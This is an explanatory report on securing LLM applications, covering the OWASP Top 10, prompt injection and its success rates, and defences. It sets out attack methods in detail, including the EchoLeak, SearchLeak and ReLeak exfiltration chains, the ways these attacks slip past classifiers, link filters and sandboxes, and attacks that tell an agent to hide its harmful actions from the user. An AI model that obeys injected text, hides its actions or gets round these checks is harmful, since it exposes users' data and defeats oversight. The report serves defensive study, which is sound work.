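# Security risks in deploying large language models in applications

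## How language model applications are built, and the OWASP list of their risks

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. On its own it can only return more text. A language model application is software that sends text to the model and uses the reply, often to take further steps such as searching a database or sending a message. Examples include customer service chatbots, coding assistants and document search tools. These applications raise new kinds of security problems because they pass strangers' text to the model, let its replies trigger actions in other systems, and depend on models and code that their developers did not write.

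### One request, from system prompt to reply

An example of a language model application is an email assistant that reads a user's messages, searches the user's files and sends replies. A supplier has emailed to ask when an invoice will be paid, and the user asks the assistant to reply.

The application starts with the system prompt, which the user never sees. It contains the developer's standing instructions, which might set the assistant's tone and limit it to the user's own mailbox. Next to it the developer puts descriptions of the tools, which are functions that the model can ask the application to run. Here, one searches files and another sends email. The developer wrote the system prompt and has good reason to trust it, but the user has to trust it without seeing it.

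The user's request comes next, and the developer trusts it up to a point. Users may do what they like with their own mail, but they should not be able to reach another customer's mail or run up an enormous bill.

To answer the supplier, the application fetches the supplier's message and adds it to the model's input. This step, called retrieval, can also bring in web pages and files. Many applications turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetch the documents whose embeddings are closest to that of the request. Neither the developer nor the user has checked the supplier's message. The user will believe some of it, such as the invoice number, but doesn't want the assistant to follow instructions in it. Anyone who knows the user's email address can add text to the model's input in this way.

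All of this reaches the model as its context window, the single sequence of text it reads before it replies. Instructions and data share that channel, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a seller of software security tools. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases with the parameterised query, which sends the command and the values separately so that a value can never act as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because although the developer can mark where the supplier's message begins and ends, the marks are only more input, and nothing forces the model to follow them.

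The model, which usually comes from another company, now produces a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Here the call might be a file search for the invoice number. The application runs the search with the user's access rights. The file store trusts the application, and the application trusts the model's text, which depends on everything in the context window, including the supplier's message. The application then adds the search results, which may also contain text written by other people, and calls the model again. This time the model produces a reply and a call to the sending tool. The supplier receives an email from the user's address and will naturally assume it comes from the user. An application that runs in a loop like this, with the model choosing tools at each step, is an agent.

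A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and where software should check it. A conventional mail program keeps such a boundary between the content of a message and its own commands, but the email assistant has none inside the context window. If the supplier, or someone posing as the supplier, includes text that makes the model act against the user's or the developer's intent, that is prompt injection. It is called indirect prompt injection when the text arrives through retrieved content. The developer can enforce rules only outside the model, by controlling what the application fetches and which tool calls it runs.

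The call for papers for SeT LLM (2024), the workshop on Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models at the machine learning conference ICLR, listed "Security of LLM deployment" as one of eleven topics without elaborating. Practitioners have described the subject in more detail.

### The OWASP Top 10 and its three editions

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. It is best known for its list of the top ten risks in web applications. Its GenAI Security Project produces a counterpart for language models, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. The list has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from Respan, which sells security tests for agents.

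In a press release of 2 September, OWASP (2026) credited the newest edition to hundreds of contributing experts. The 30,000 members mentioned in the same release are the project's LinkedIn followers, not people who worked on the list. Security companies sponsor the project, and its founder, Steve Wilson, is an executive at one of them, Exabeam. So some of the people behind the ranking also sell protection against the risks in it. Their votes are useful because they see the attacks, but they have a stake in the result.

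OWASP published the first edition of its list in 2023. The second is labelled 2025, though OWASP dated it 18 November 2024. The third, for 2026, came out at the start of August 2026. OWASP (2026) dates its release page 3 August, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives 4 August.

Several risks changed names between editions, mostly because OWASP widened them. The 2023 entry "model denial of service", an attack that takes the model offline, became "unbounded consumption" in 2025, which also covers runaway costs and the separate 2023 entry on model theft. "Overreliance" became "misinformation", which moved the focus from the careless user to the faulty output. "Training data poisoning" became "data and model poisoning" because an attacker can plant harmful material at other stages too. OWASP dropped "insecure plugin design" and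 divided its content between excessive agency (what a tool may do) and supply chain (where the tool came from). The 2025 edition also added system prompt leakage, which the 2026 edition renamed "hidden context exposure", and vector and embedding weaknesses.

The numbering has also changed, so a finding filed under a code is hard to interpret without the year. Respan's comparison of the editions shows that LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026.

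| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text that the model reads makes it act against the developer's or the user's intent |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Private data reaches someone with no right to it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | An outside model, dataset or code package is faulty or malicious |
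| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone plants harmful material in training data or in documents that the application searches |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests use up computing power or money without limit |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A person or a program acts on a false but credible answer |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | Outsiders learn instructions or tool descriptions that the application hides from users |
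| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in similarity search return planted documents or reveal private ones |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The application passes the model's output to other software without checking it |

A risk can fall in rank without becoming a smaller problem, because the list has only ten places and any entry that rises moves another down. Improper output handling fell furthest, even though OWASP widened that entry in the same edition to include insecure code from coding assistants.

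In 2026, OWASP also distinguished between a model that serves as a component of an application and a model that acts by itself, with tools, memory and effects on other systems. A separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers the second case. Both lists apply to the email assistant, and OWASP advises reading them together for such systems.

Misinformation can occur without an attacker. OWASP defines it as output that is wrong, incomplete, unsupported or misleading, and credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. If the email assistant invents a payment date, the supplier may plan around it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by a maker of security scanners, gives the example of an engineer who spends three hours looking for a critical flaw that a coding assistant made up. OWASP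 recommends tying answers to current, authoritative sources and verifying claims before anything acts on them.

Unbounded consumption is a risk because sending a request to a large model costs far less than processing it, so an attacker can cause a large bill or an outage for almost nothing. Agents widen this gap because one request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, as Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security explained to ReversingLabs. An agent stuck in a loop does the same damage without an attacker. Limiting the number of requests does not help much when a single request can cost so much, so OWASP now asks for spending caps and automatic cut-offs.

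Hidden context exposure is the leak of any text that the application puts in the context window but does not show the user, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, and retrieved internal policy text. Such leaks are often harmless, but they become serious when the text contains a password or shows an attacker which tools exist and what rules they follow. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders will discover all of the hidden text, to keep credentials out of it, and never to rely on it as the only control over who may do what, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with the project.

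### How OWASP combined a vote with an incident record

Earlier editions ranked the risks by practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to categorize the records, and 6,639 of them (86 percent) had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose these weights so that one noisy year of data could move an entry by a tier but not overturn the consensus.

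The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on two risks. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents. They ranked prompt injection first, though it would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone.

The stated weights do not fully explain why prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had averaged positions, prompt injection, which was first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti says the vote and incidents fully agree, would have scored about 2 if both ranked it second, and the lower score would have put it first. Prompt injection's first place therefore comes from the practitioners, probably because the calculation used scores rather than positions and its lead in the vote was large enough to outweigh its low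 incident score, or otherwise because someone made an editorial decision.

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", explaining that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). This is plausible and surely part of the reason, but several other things would produce the same low count.

One difficulty is labelling. Suppose an injected instruction in a message makes the email assistant, which has permission to search every file, send a confidential contract to a stranger. This incident involves prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure, and a classifier that has to choose one label will probably choose the visible harm. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes OWASP's own diagram of the ten risks, which presents them as stages of an attack rather than as alternatives,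 with entry points on the outside, amplifiers such as excessive agency in the middle and the resulting harm at the centre. Vulnerability databases add to the difficulty because they classify the defect in the code. If a program executes whatever the model writes, the advisory will list the defect as "code injection", even if the attacker got in through a prompt.

Public catalogues of software flaws also have limited coverage. The best known, CVE, does not promise to include every disclosed flaw, and Jericho (2015) complained in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* that news stories based on vulnerability counts left out this limit. The gap is probably wider for prompt injection. Such catalogues suit flaws in named products that customers must patch, whereas a company that finds its own assistant has been misled can tighten the assistant's permissions without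 telling anyone. The company may also never notice the attack, because the logged actions, such as searching files and sending an email, can look like normal use.

The low count may also be accurate, at least for that period. Attackers may have rarely used prompt injection because stolen passwords were easier to use or because few assistants had access to anything worth stealing.

Another weakness of the defence effect is that effort alone cannot explain why the incident count is low for injection but high for sensitive information disclosure, since companies work hard to prevent data leaks too. The defences against injection would have to work far better than those against leaks. OWASP does not believe that they do, since its central advice is to assume that attackers will fool the model and to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when that happens. Wilson told ReversingLabs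 that injection techniques are advancing faster than models are learning to detect them. Low counts alone are far from enough to support Invicti's conclusion that "the defenses are working".

The high count for misinformation deserves the same suspicion. It may come partly from the choice of sources, since a database of AI harms will naturally contain many systems that gave wrong answers. But people who defend systems against attackers may well underrate a failure that involves no attacker. As the security engineer Advait Patel pointed out to ReversingLabs, the vote measures worry, while the record measures reported harm.

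A raw count of incidents also gives a leaked system prompt the same weight as an emptied mailbox. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of 7,725 cases that may overlap with OWASP's, mixes real events with researchers' demonstrations and grades its entries as curated, reviewed or automatic. Above all, nobody knows how many applications were running, how many attacks people tried on them, or how many of those attacks failed, so a count of incidents can't be turned into a rate. In experiments, researchers launch the attacks themselves, so they can count the attempts and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches their goal.

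## Prompt injection: how text that a model reads becomes an instruction

SQL injection worked because programs pasted whatever a visitor typed, such as a customer's name, into a command written in SQL, the language that databases use. A visitor could type a closing quotation mark to end the name early, then add another command, which the database would run. Parameterised queries fixed this by having the database work out the structure of the command before it receives the name, so nothing in the name can change that structure.

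A language model has no separate step that distinguishes instructions from other text. It splits the whole context window into short pieces of text and passes them all through the same network, which computes the next piece from everything before it. Developers train models to treat text inside certain markers as retrieved content rather than instructions, but this is only a learned tendency, and attackers can write text that imitates the markers.

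Even if engineers built a model with a separate channel for data, the harder part of the problem would remain, because people use these applications so that documents can influence what happens next. If the user tells the email assistant to do whatever the supplier's message asks, the request in that message becomes legitimate. A customer's name in a database never needs to act as a command, but whether a sentence in an email should count as an instruction depends on what it means and what the user wants, which no parser can settle in advance.

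### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A customer might persuade a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions or reveal its system prompt, and the developer bears most of the harm. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party, and the victim is usually an innocent user.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its maker's safety rules, for instance by producing instructions for a weapon. The model doesn't have to be part of an application. Prompt injection often breaks no safety rule, because sending an email or marking one as read is an ordinary action that is harmful only when the user did not want it.

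Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, since an attacker can plant a jailbreak in a web page. In 2023, Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) found that the same kind of text was not blocked when the chatbot read it in a page. Their paper, *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection".

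### The 2023 demonstrations

Greshake and colleagues described four ways to deliver an injection. An attacker can place it where the application will retrieve it, such as on a web page pushed up the search rankings or in a public code package. They can also send it, typically by email, or trick users into copying it from a website and pasting it into a chatbot. The fourth category, hidden injection, covers ways to conceal injections delivered by the other three methods. The attacker can use a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one, put the text inside an image, or encode it in a form that the model decodes.

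The researchers sorted the possible harm into six kinds and built demonstrations of each. They tested Bing Chat, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and mock applications of their own, which ran on OpenAI's models and could use search, email, an address book and memory.

| Threat | Demonstrations | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The chatbot coaxes out the user's real name and puts it in a link that would carry it to the attacker | Bing Chat, mock application |
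| Fraud | The chatbot announces a gift card and asks the user to verify an account | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Malicious links appear among the suggested reading; an email assistant forwards the injection to the user's contacts | Bing Chat; mock application |
| Intrusion | The model fetches new orders from the attacker's server, or reinfects itself from its memory; a planted comment alters code suggestions | Mock application; GitHub Copilot |
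| Manipulated content | The chatbot gives false summaries, slants political answers or suppresses a news source | Bing Chat |
| Availability | The chatbot gets stuck in long background tasks or garbles its own search queries | Bing Chat |

An attacker could give the model a goal without specifying how to achieve it. In the information-gathering test, the injected instructions were to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and they included no tactics. The user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about the user's plans, learned that the user was a journalist and asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" community with a personal code.

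In the memory demonstration, an injection made the mock assistant save part of the attack to its long-term notes. The assistant behaved normally after it was reset, but when the user asked it to look up the previous conversation, it read the saved text and came back under the attacker's control. The attack only made it talk like a pirate, but it could have used any other instruction. An injection can therefore outlast the conversation in which it arrived, and deleting the original web page would not remove it.

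In the email demonstration, the mock assistant read a message containing an injection, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the injection to them. If the recipients' assistants also read mail automatically, the message would spread like a computer worm. The mock tools returned only prepared content, so the test showed only the forwarding step.

These demonstrations were qualitative. Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates, arguing that conversations vary too much for a simple count, though they noted that their injections often worked on the first draft, even with spelling mistakes. To avoid harming real users, they tested Bing Chat on pages stored on their own computers. Some demonstrations started from a model that was already under the attacker's control. In GitHub Copilot, the planted comment worked in small examples but had much less effect in larger programs, where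 it competed with other code for a place in the context window. The paper established that the attack was possible and took little effort. Later, much larger tests measured how often it works and against which models.

### How often attacks succeed

The security company Gray Swan, working with several AI companies and government institutes, ran a three-week public competition in indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2 percent). Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

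In one scenario, which closely resembles the email assistant, a user asks the agent to check for urgent messages, and a fake marketing email makes it mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. To win, contestants usually had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final reply. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the action, and a language model graded how well the reply concealed it.

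Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know so much. The researchers had also asked for the companies' protective filters to be off. But the rates count only attacks that the model concealed from the user, and an attacker who wants to steal a file may not care whether the user notices afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those, so its hijack rate without the concealment requirement was about twice the published figure.

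More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between scores on a hard science exam and attack success was weak and statistically insignificant, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more. One attack template, which told the model it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. That suggests a general weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions, rather than one company's mistake.

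Those models are now old, and newer ones have done better in tests. On a Gray Swan test that allows 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's own test of browser agents, no attack worked against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios. That is an impressive result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real browsing tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent.

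In OpenAI's tests, its models failed far more often against indirect prompt injection than against direct injection. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and an average of 3.77 percent of indirect ones, as TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its successor, GPT-6 Sol, failed on 0.01 percent of direct attacks and 2.87 percent of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If the tests stayed the same, direct failures fell by about four-fifths and indirect failures by about a quarter.

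Anthropic reported in the *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with Claude Opus 5.5, that the model performed "similarly or better than" Opus 5 on every injection test. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), shortened this to "more resistant". But Anthropic also wrote in the card that the new model is more likely than previous ones to follow malicious instructions. This regression presumably concerns a situation that the reported injection tests do not cover. One candidate is text that users paste into their own messages, which would be the third of the four delivery routes from 2023. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists such text among the areas where the model behaves differently from Opus 5.

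Models from different companies are harder to compare than successive models from one company, because companies report different tests. According to a comparison by the technology news site VentureBeat, in spring 2026 Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent, some of them with up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks and Google published no injection test.

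### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 roughly fit this formula for ten attempts but not for a hundred. On a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, one attempt succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, ten attempts 33.6 percent and a hundred attempts 63 percent, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With p = 0.047, the formula predicts 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for a hundred.

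The prediction fails because 4.7 percent is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. If a hundred scenarios each have a 5 percent success rate, attacks will succeed in about 40 of them within ten tries each and in nearly all within a hundred. If ten scenarios instead have a 50 percent rate and the other ninety have a rate of zero, the average is still 5 percent, but attacks will never succeed in more than ten. The chance of at least one success in k tries, 1 − (1 − p)^k, rises ever more slowly as the success rate p grows, so spreading the same average over unequal scenarios always lowers how many are expected to see a success. Tries that resemble one another also add less than independent ones would.

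The competition shows the same pattern. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or about 320 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If each attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of success and attempts were spread evenly, at least one attack should have succeeded in roughly 80 percent of the scenarios. Attacks succeeded in only 13 of them, or 35 percent. The comparison is rough because contestants did not divide their effort evenly, but the difference is large.

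Many tasks seem to resist prolonged attack, which should give developers some reassurance. But attackers can choose which task to target. Even if the average success rate is low, attacks may succeed almost immediately on a few tasks, and a competent attacker will look for those.

The rate per attempt also mostly measures how hard it is to find a working attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Someone who has privately found a working attack can send it to thousands of people who use that model, and the 0.5 percent figure is almost useless for estimating the risk to those people.

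### Defences in the model and around it

The main defence inside the model is training it to rank instructions by their source, which is called the instruction hierarchy. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's request, and retrieved text has no authority of its own. During training, developers present conflicts between these sources and reward replies that follow the higher-ranked one. This probably works better against direct attacks than indirect ones, because the conflict tends to be visible when a user demands something the system prompt forbids. An indirect attack can ask for something that looks like part of the job, as the marketing email did, leaving the model with no stated rule to apply.

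Training of this kind needs a supply of attacks, and people write them slowly. OpenAI therefore uses GPT-Red, a model that generates attacks automatically, and Gray Swan has a similar system called Shade. A lab can train its model on the attacks that succeed, generate new ones against the improved model, and repeat. The gains may be real but partly specific to the attacker used in training. A model trained against one automated attacker should do well when tested by it, and OpenAI's 0.05 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol was measured against GPT-Red.

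Other defences work outside the model. An input classifier is a separate program that inspects incoming text and blocks or flags suspected injections before the main model acts on them. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft also uses "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so that the model can more easily distinguish it from trusted text. Anthropic combined improved classifiers with model training in its browser extension. An attacker that adapted its methods still succeeded 1 percent of the time, which the company considered a meaningful risk.

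Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a simple classifier will miss an injection that is encoded or phrased in an unusual way, while a classifier capable of decoding it is itself a language model reading hostile text, so an attacker can try to inject that model too.

All of these defences look better in tests with fixed attacks than they would against a determined attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack. Such tests replay stored attacks, often gathered from older or weaker models. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Milad Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of zero. In the competition data, none of the stored attacks that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so Opus would have had a perfect score on a test built from those attacks alone. Yet contestants who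 attacked Opus directly broke it, and their successful attacks also worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time.

Zou, in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, also complained that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security. Zou is a senior figure at Gray Swan, which sells adaptive testing, but the transfer results support the complaint. More recently, PromptArmor, another security vendor, built attacks around long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successes against leading models from every provider, and describes its benchmark as the only known one with any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is correct, every other known benchmark would have missed that model's vulnerability.

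### Whether injection can be solved

According to the blog SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved in the model itself, because current designs cannot reliably separate data from instructions. The Decoder's article on Opus 5 noted that OpenAI has made a similar admission, though the article's headline suggested that Anthropic may have solved the problem for browsers.

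These positions conflict less than they seem to. A parameterised query is guaranteed to work however clever the attacker is, while the protection from training can only be measured as a failure rate on the attacks that someone thought to try. Training can't give a guarantee because the model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, but failures need not be common. People have no such boundary either, yet most of them delete most phishing emails. A model could in principle become so good at judging what its user wants that successful attacks would be rare and difficult.

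Figures since 2025 give good evidence that today's models are safer than Bing Chat was in 2023, but it is much too early to call the problem solved. The best scores come mainly from the companies' own tests, and indirect attacks still succeed a few percent of the time in OpenAI's. The attackers in these experiments were also competing for modest prizes, which totalled $40,000 for the whole competition. A working attack on an assistant with access to a company's bank account would be worth a good deal more. The low rates justify letting an assistant summarise a stranger's email, but not letting it pay the stranger's invoice unsupervised.

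Injection has also occurred outside experiments. Greshake and colleagues noted that by 2023 people were already putting instructions to Bing Chat on their personal web pages. A far more serious case was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. It is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. According to Cross, it showed that an indirect injection could extract private data without the user clicking on anything.

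## Tool use: how a misled model does damage, and how design limits it

A misled model can do damage when other software acts on its text, for example by sending an email, deleting a file or loading an image. The same injection might make one assistant write an odd summary and another forward the user's contracts to a stranger. Since developers can't rule out injection, they have to decide in advance what a misled model can do.

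### Excessive agency in the email assistant

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that allows unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output to lead to damaging actions, whatever the cause. Prompt injection, a badly worded request or an invented fact can all trigger the same action. OWASP traces the problem to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

Functionality is what the tools can do. The email assistant needs to read mail, search files and reply. If its developer installs a ready-made mail package, the package may also delete messages, and a misled model can call that function even though the product never uses it. Open-ended tools are worse. A developer who wants the assistant to save a file could let it run any command on the computer, but a tool that only saves files would limit what a misled model can do.

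Permissions are the access rights that those tools have in other systems. If the file search logs in through one account with access to every employee's files, a misled model may be able to fetch a colleague's salary letter. If it logs in as the user, the file store will block the request. OWASP recommends enforcing permissions in the file store rather than relying on the model.

Autonomy is how much the assistant does without anyone's agreement, such as sending a reply that the user has never seen.

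OWASP gives the example of a mailbox assistant that needs only to summarise messages. A read-only tool, a read-only login, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each stop a malicious email from making the assistant forward the inbox. An assistant that answers suppliers has to send email, but its developer can still narrow the function, for instance with a tool that replies only within an existing conversation. The model then can't choose a new recipient, although an attacker who started the conversation would still get the reply.

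### Three conditions for data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The email assistant has all three.

A developer can prevent data theft by removing any one of three conditions. An assistant without access to private data has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only text its owner trusts, the attacker has no way to give it instructions. If it can't send anything out, the model may still gather secrets, but the attacker never receives them. Email is private and contains text from strangers, so the developer of an email assistant can usually restrict only its ability to send information out.

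Meta has a similar "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of the three properties in any session that runs without human approval. Meta's third property includes changing things as well as communicating externally. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, an OWASP contributor, called both ideas helpful but incomplete, and said that researchers had already shown attacks with only two properties present. This doesn't refute Willison, whose conditions concern theft. An agent with no way to send data out can still delete files or mislead its user. A more awkward problem is that developers may wrongly think they have removed the way out.

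### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In 2025 it could not send email, and only people inside the organisation could use it, but researchers at Aim Security still found a way for an outsider to extract data from it. Ravia (2025) gave the team's account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) matched each step of the attack to the safeguard that failed.

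The attack started with one email. The researchers phrased its instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and Microsoft's classifier for catching injections missed them.

The email then had to get into the context window. Copilot fetches what seems relevant to the user's question, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on different office subjects, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. In their tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics. They called the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything, though the victim still had to ask Copilot a question.

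The context window now held the attacker's instructions alongside the user's chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the mailbox, stored files and Teams conversations. The instructions made Copilot put the most sensitive item in a web address on the attacker's server. Servers record the addresses that visitors request, so any request for that address would give the attacker that item.

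Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. A user must still click a link, whereas a browser loads images automatically, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image instead. The page's content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images, did not include the attacker's server. It did include Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service would fetch any address it was given. The browser requested the image from Teams, Teams requested it from the attacker's server, and the secret went out with that request. The researchers had also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer did not reveal the source of the attack.

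Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. EchoLeak was demonstrated on a live product, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began stripping the overlooked kinds of link and image from incoming outside mail, and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of such mail. Keeping outside mail from the assistant removes the exposure to untrusted content, but also prevents it from answering a supplier's email.

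### When software trusts the model's output

Copilot wrote an answer, and the browser turned part of it into a network request that sent the data without Copilot calling a tool. OWASP calls this improper output handling, because the browser acted on output that Copilot's filter had not properly checked. A program that runs a database command exactly as the model wrote it has the same fault. Even an application with no tools can have this fault, so a list of its tools does not cover everything a misled model can do.

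*SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes a clearer case, also in Copilot. The attacker sent the victim a link to Copilot's search page with instructions hidden in the address. Microsoft neutralised images in Copilot's answers only after Copilot had finished writing, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image by then. Bing, which was on the list of permitted sites, passed the request to the attacker's server. Varonis advises developers to clean output as it is displayed and to review every permitted site that fetches addresses for others. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it and found no malicious use.

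### The same pattern in December 2026

In 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, announced three new ways to steal data through Copilot without a click, in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Each starts with an unread email that Copilot retrieves when the user asks an ordinary work question, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

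One attack used an image that Bing fetched, months after Microsoft had patched SearchLeak. Another made Copilot save a document with the stolen data inside a link, which Microsoft's background software later opened. The third used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no network access. The researchers got around the restriction and sent the data directly to an outside server. They reported all three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft patched the sandbox flaw in September, but the other two stayed open until November. Cato knows of no affected customers.

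Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in complaining that "too little progress has been made", but the record supports the complaint. Willison noticed in 2025 that companies nearly always fix these flaws by closing the particular way out. This protects customers quickly, but each new feature can open another way out. Copilot had gained the ability to write files and run code, and the researchers used both.

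### Sandboxes, blocked channels and human approval

A sandbox limits what a misled agent can reach, whatever the model outputs, but only if the agent can't change the restrictions. Fogel described attacks in which an agent's output redefined the limits of its sandbox. He also found that lists of approved commands sometimes made an attack easier, because the attacker needed only commands already on the list. A command that is harmless in one task can be harmful in another, and a list of command names can't distinguish the two cases.

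Blocking outward channels works only if the developer has found them all. An image, a link preview or a file that another service will open can carry data out. Blocking everything except a few permitted destinations is safer, but EchoLeak and SearchLeak both used permitted ones.

Human approval works only if people read what they approve, and browser warnings provide good evidence on whether they do. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about website certificates, but only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing. People probably ignore the kind of warning that is usually a false alarm, and an agent that asks permission for every small step produces requests of that kind.

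Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent accept 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests presumably deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but users who approve so many may start doing it out of habit. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions so that the user sees fewer requests. This may well be safer than relying on a bored user, but the reviewer also makes mistakes. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, the reviewer missed 17 percent of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users had asked for. Anthropic has since made the mode the default on three of its plans, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

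The application also has to verify that a person gave the approval. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, has built-in tasks that start with a click. In July 2026 Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension could forge that click for one of these tasks and make the assistant read the user's mail. With the setting "Act without asking" on, this happened silently, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security*.

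User approval is most useful when requests are rare and specific. A user can easily judge whether to send a particular date to a particular supplier. The application can limit itself to such requests only if it tracks where each piece of data came from and where it is going.

### CaMeL: a plan that strangers' text cannot change

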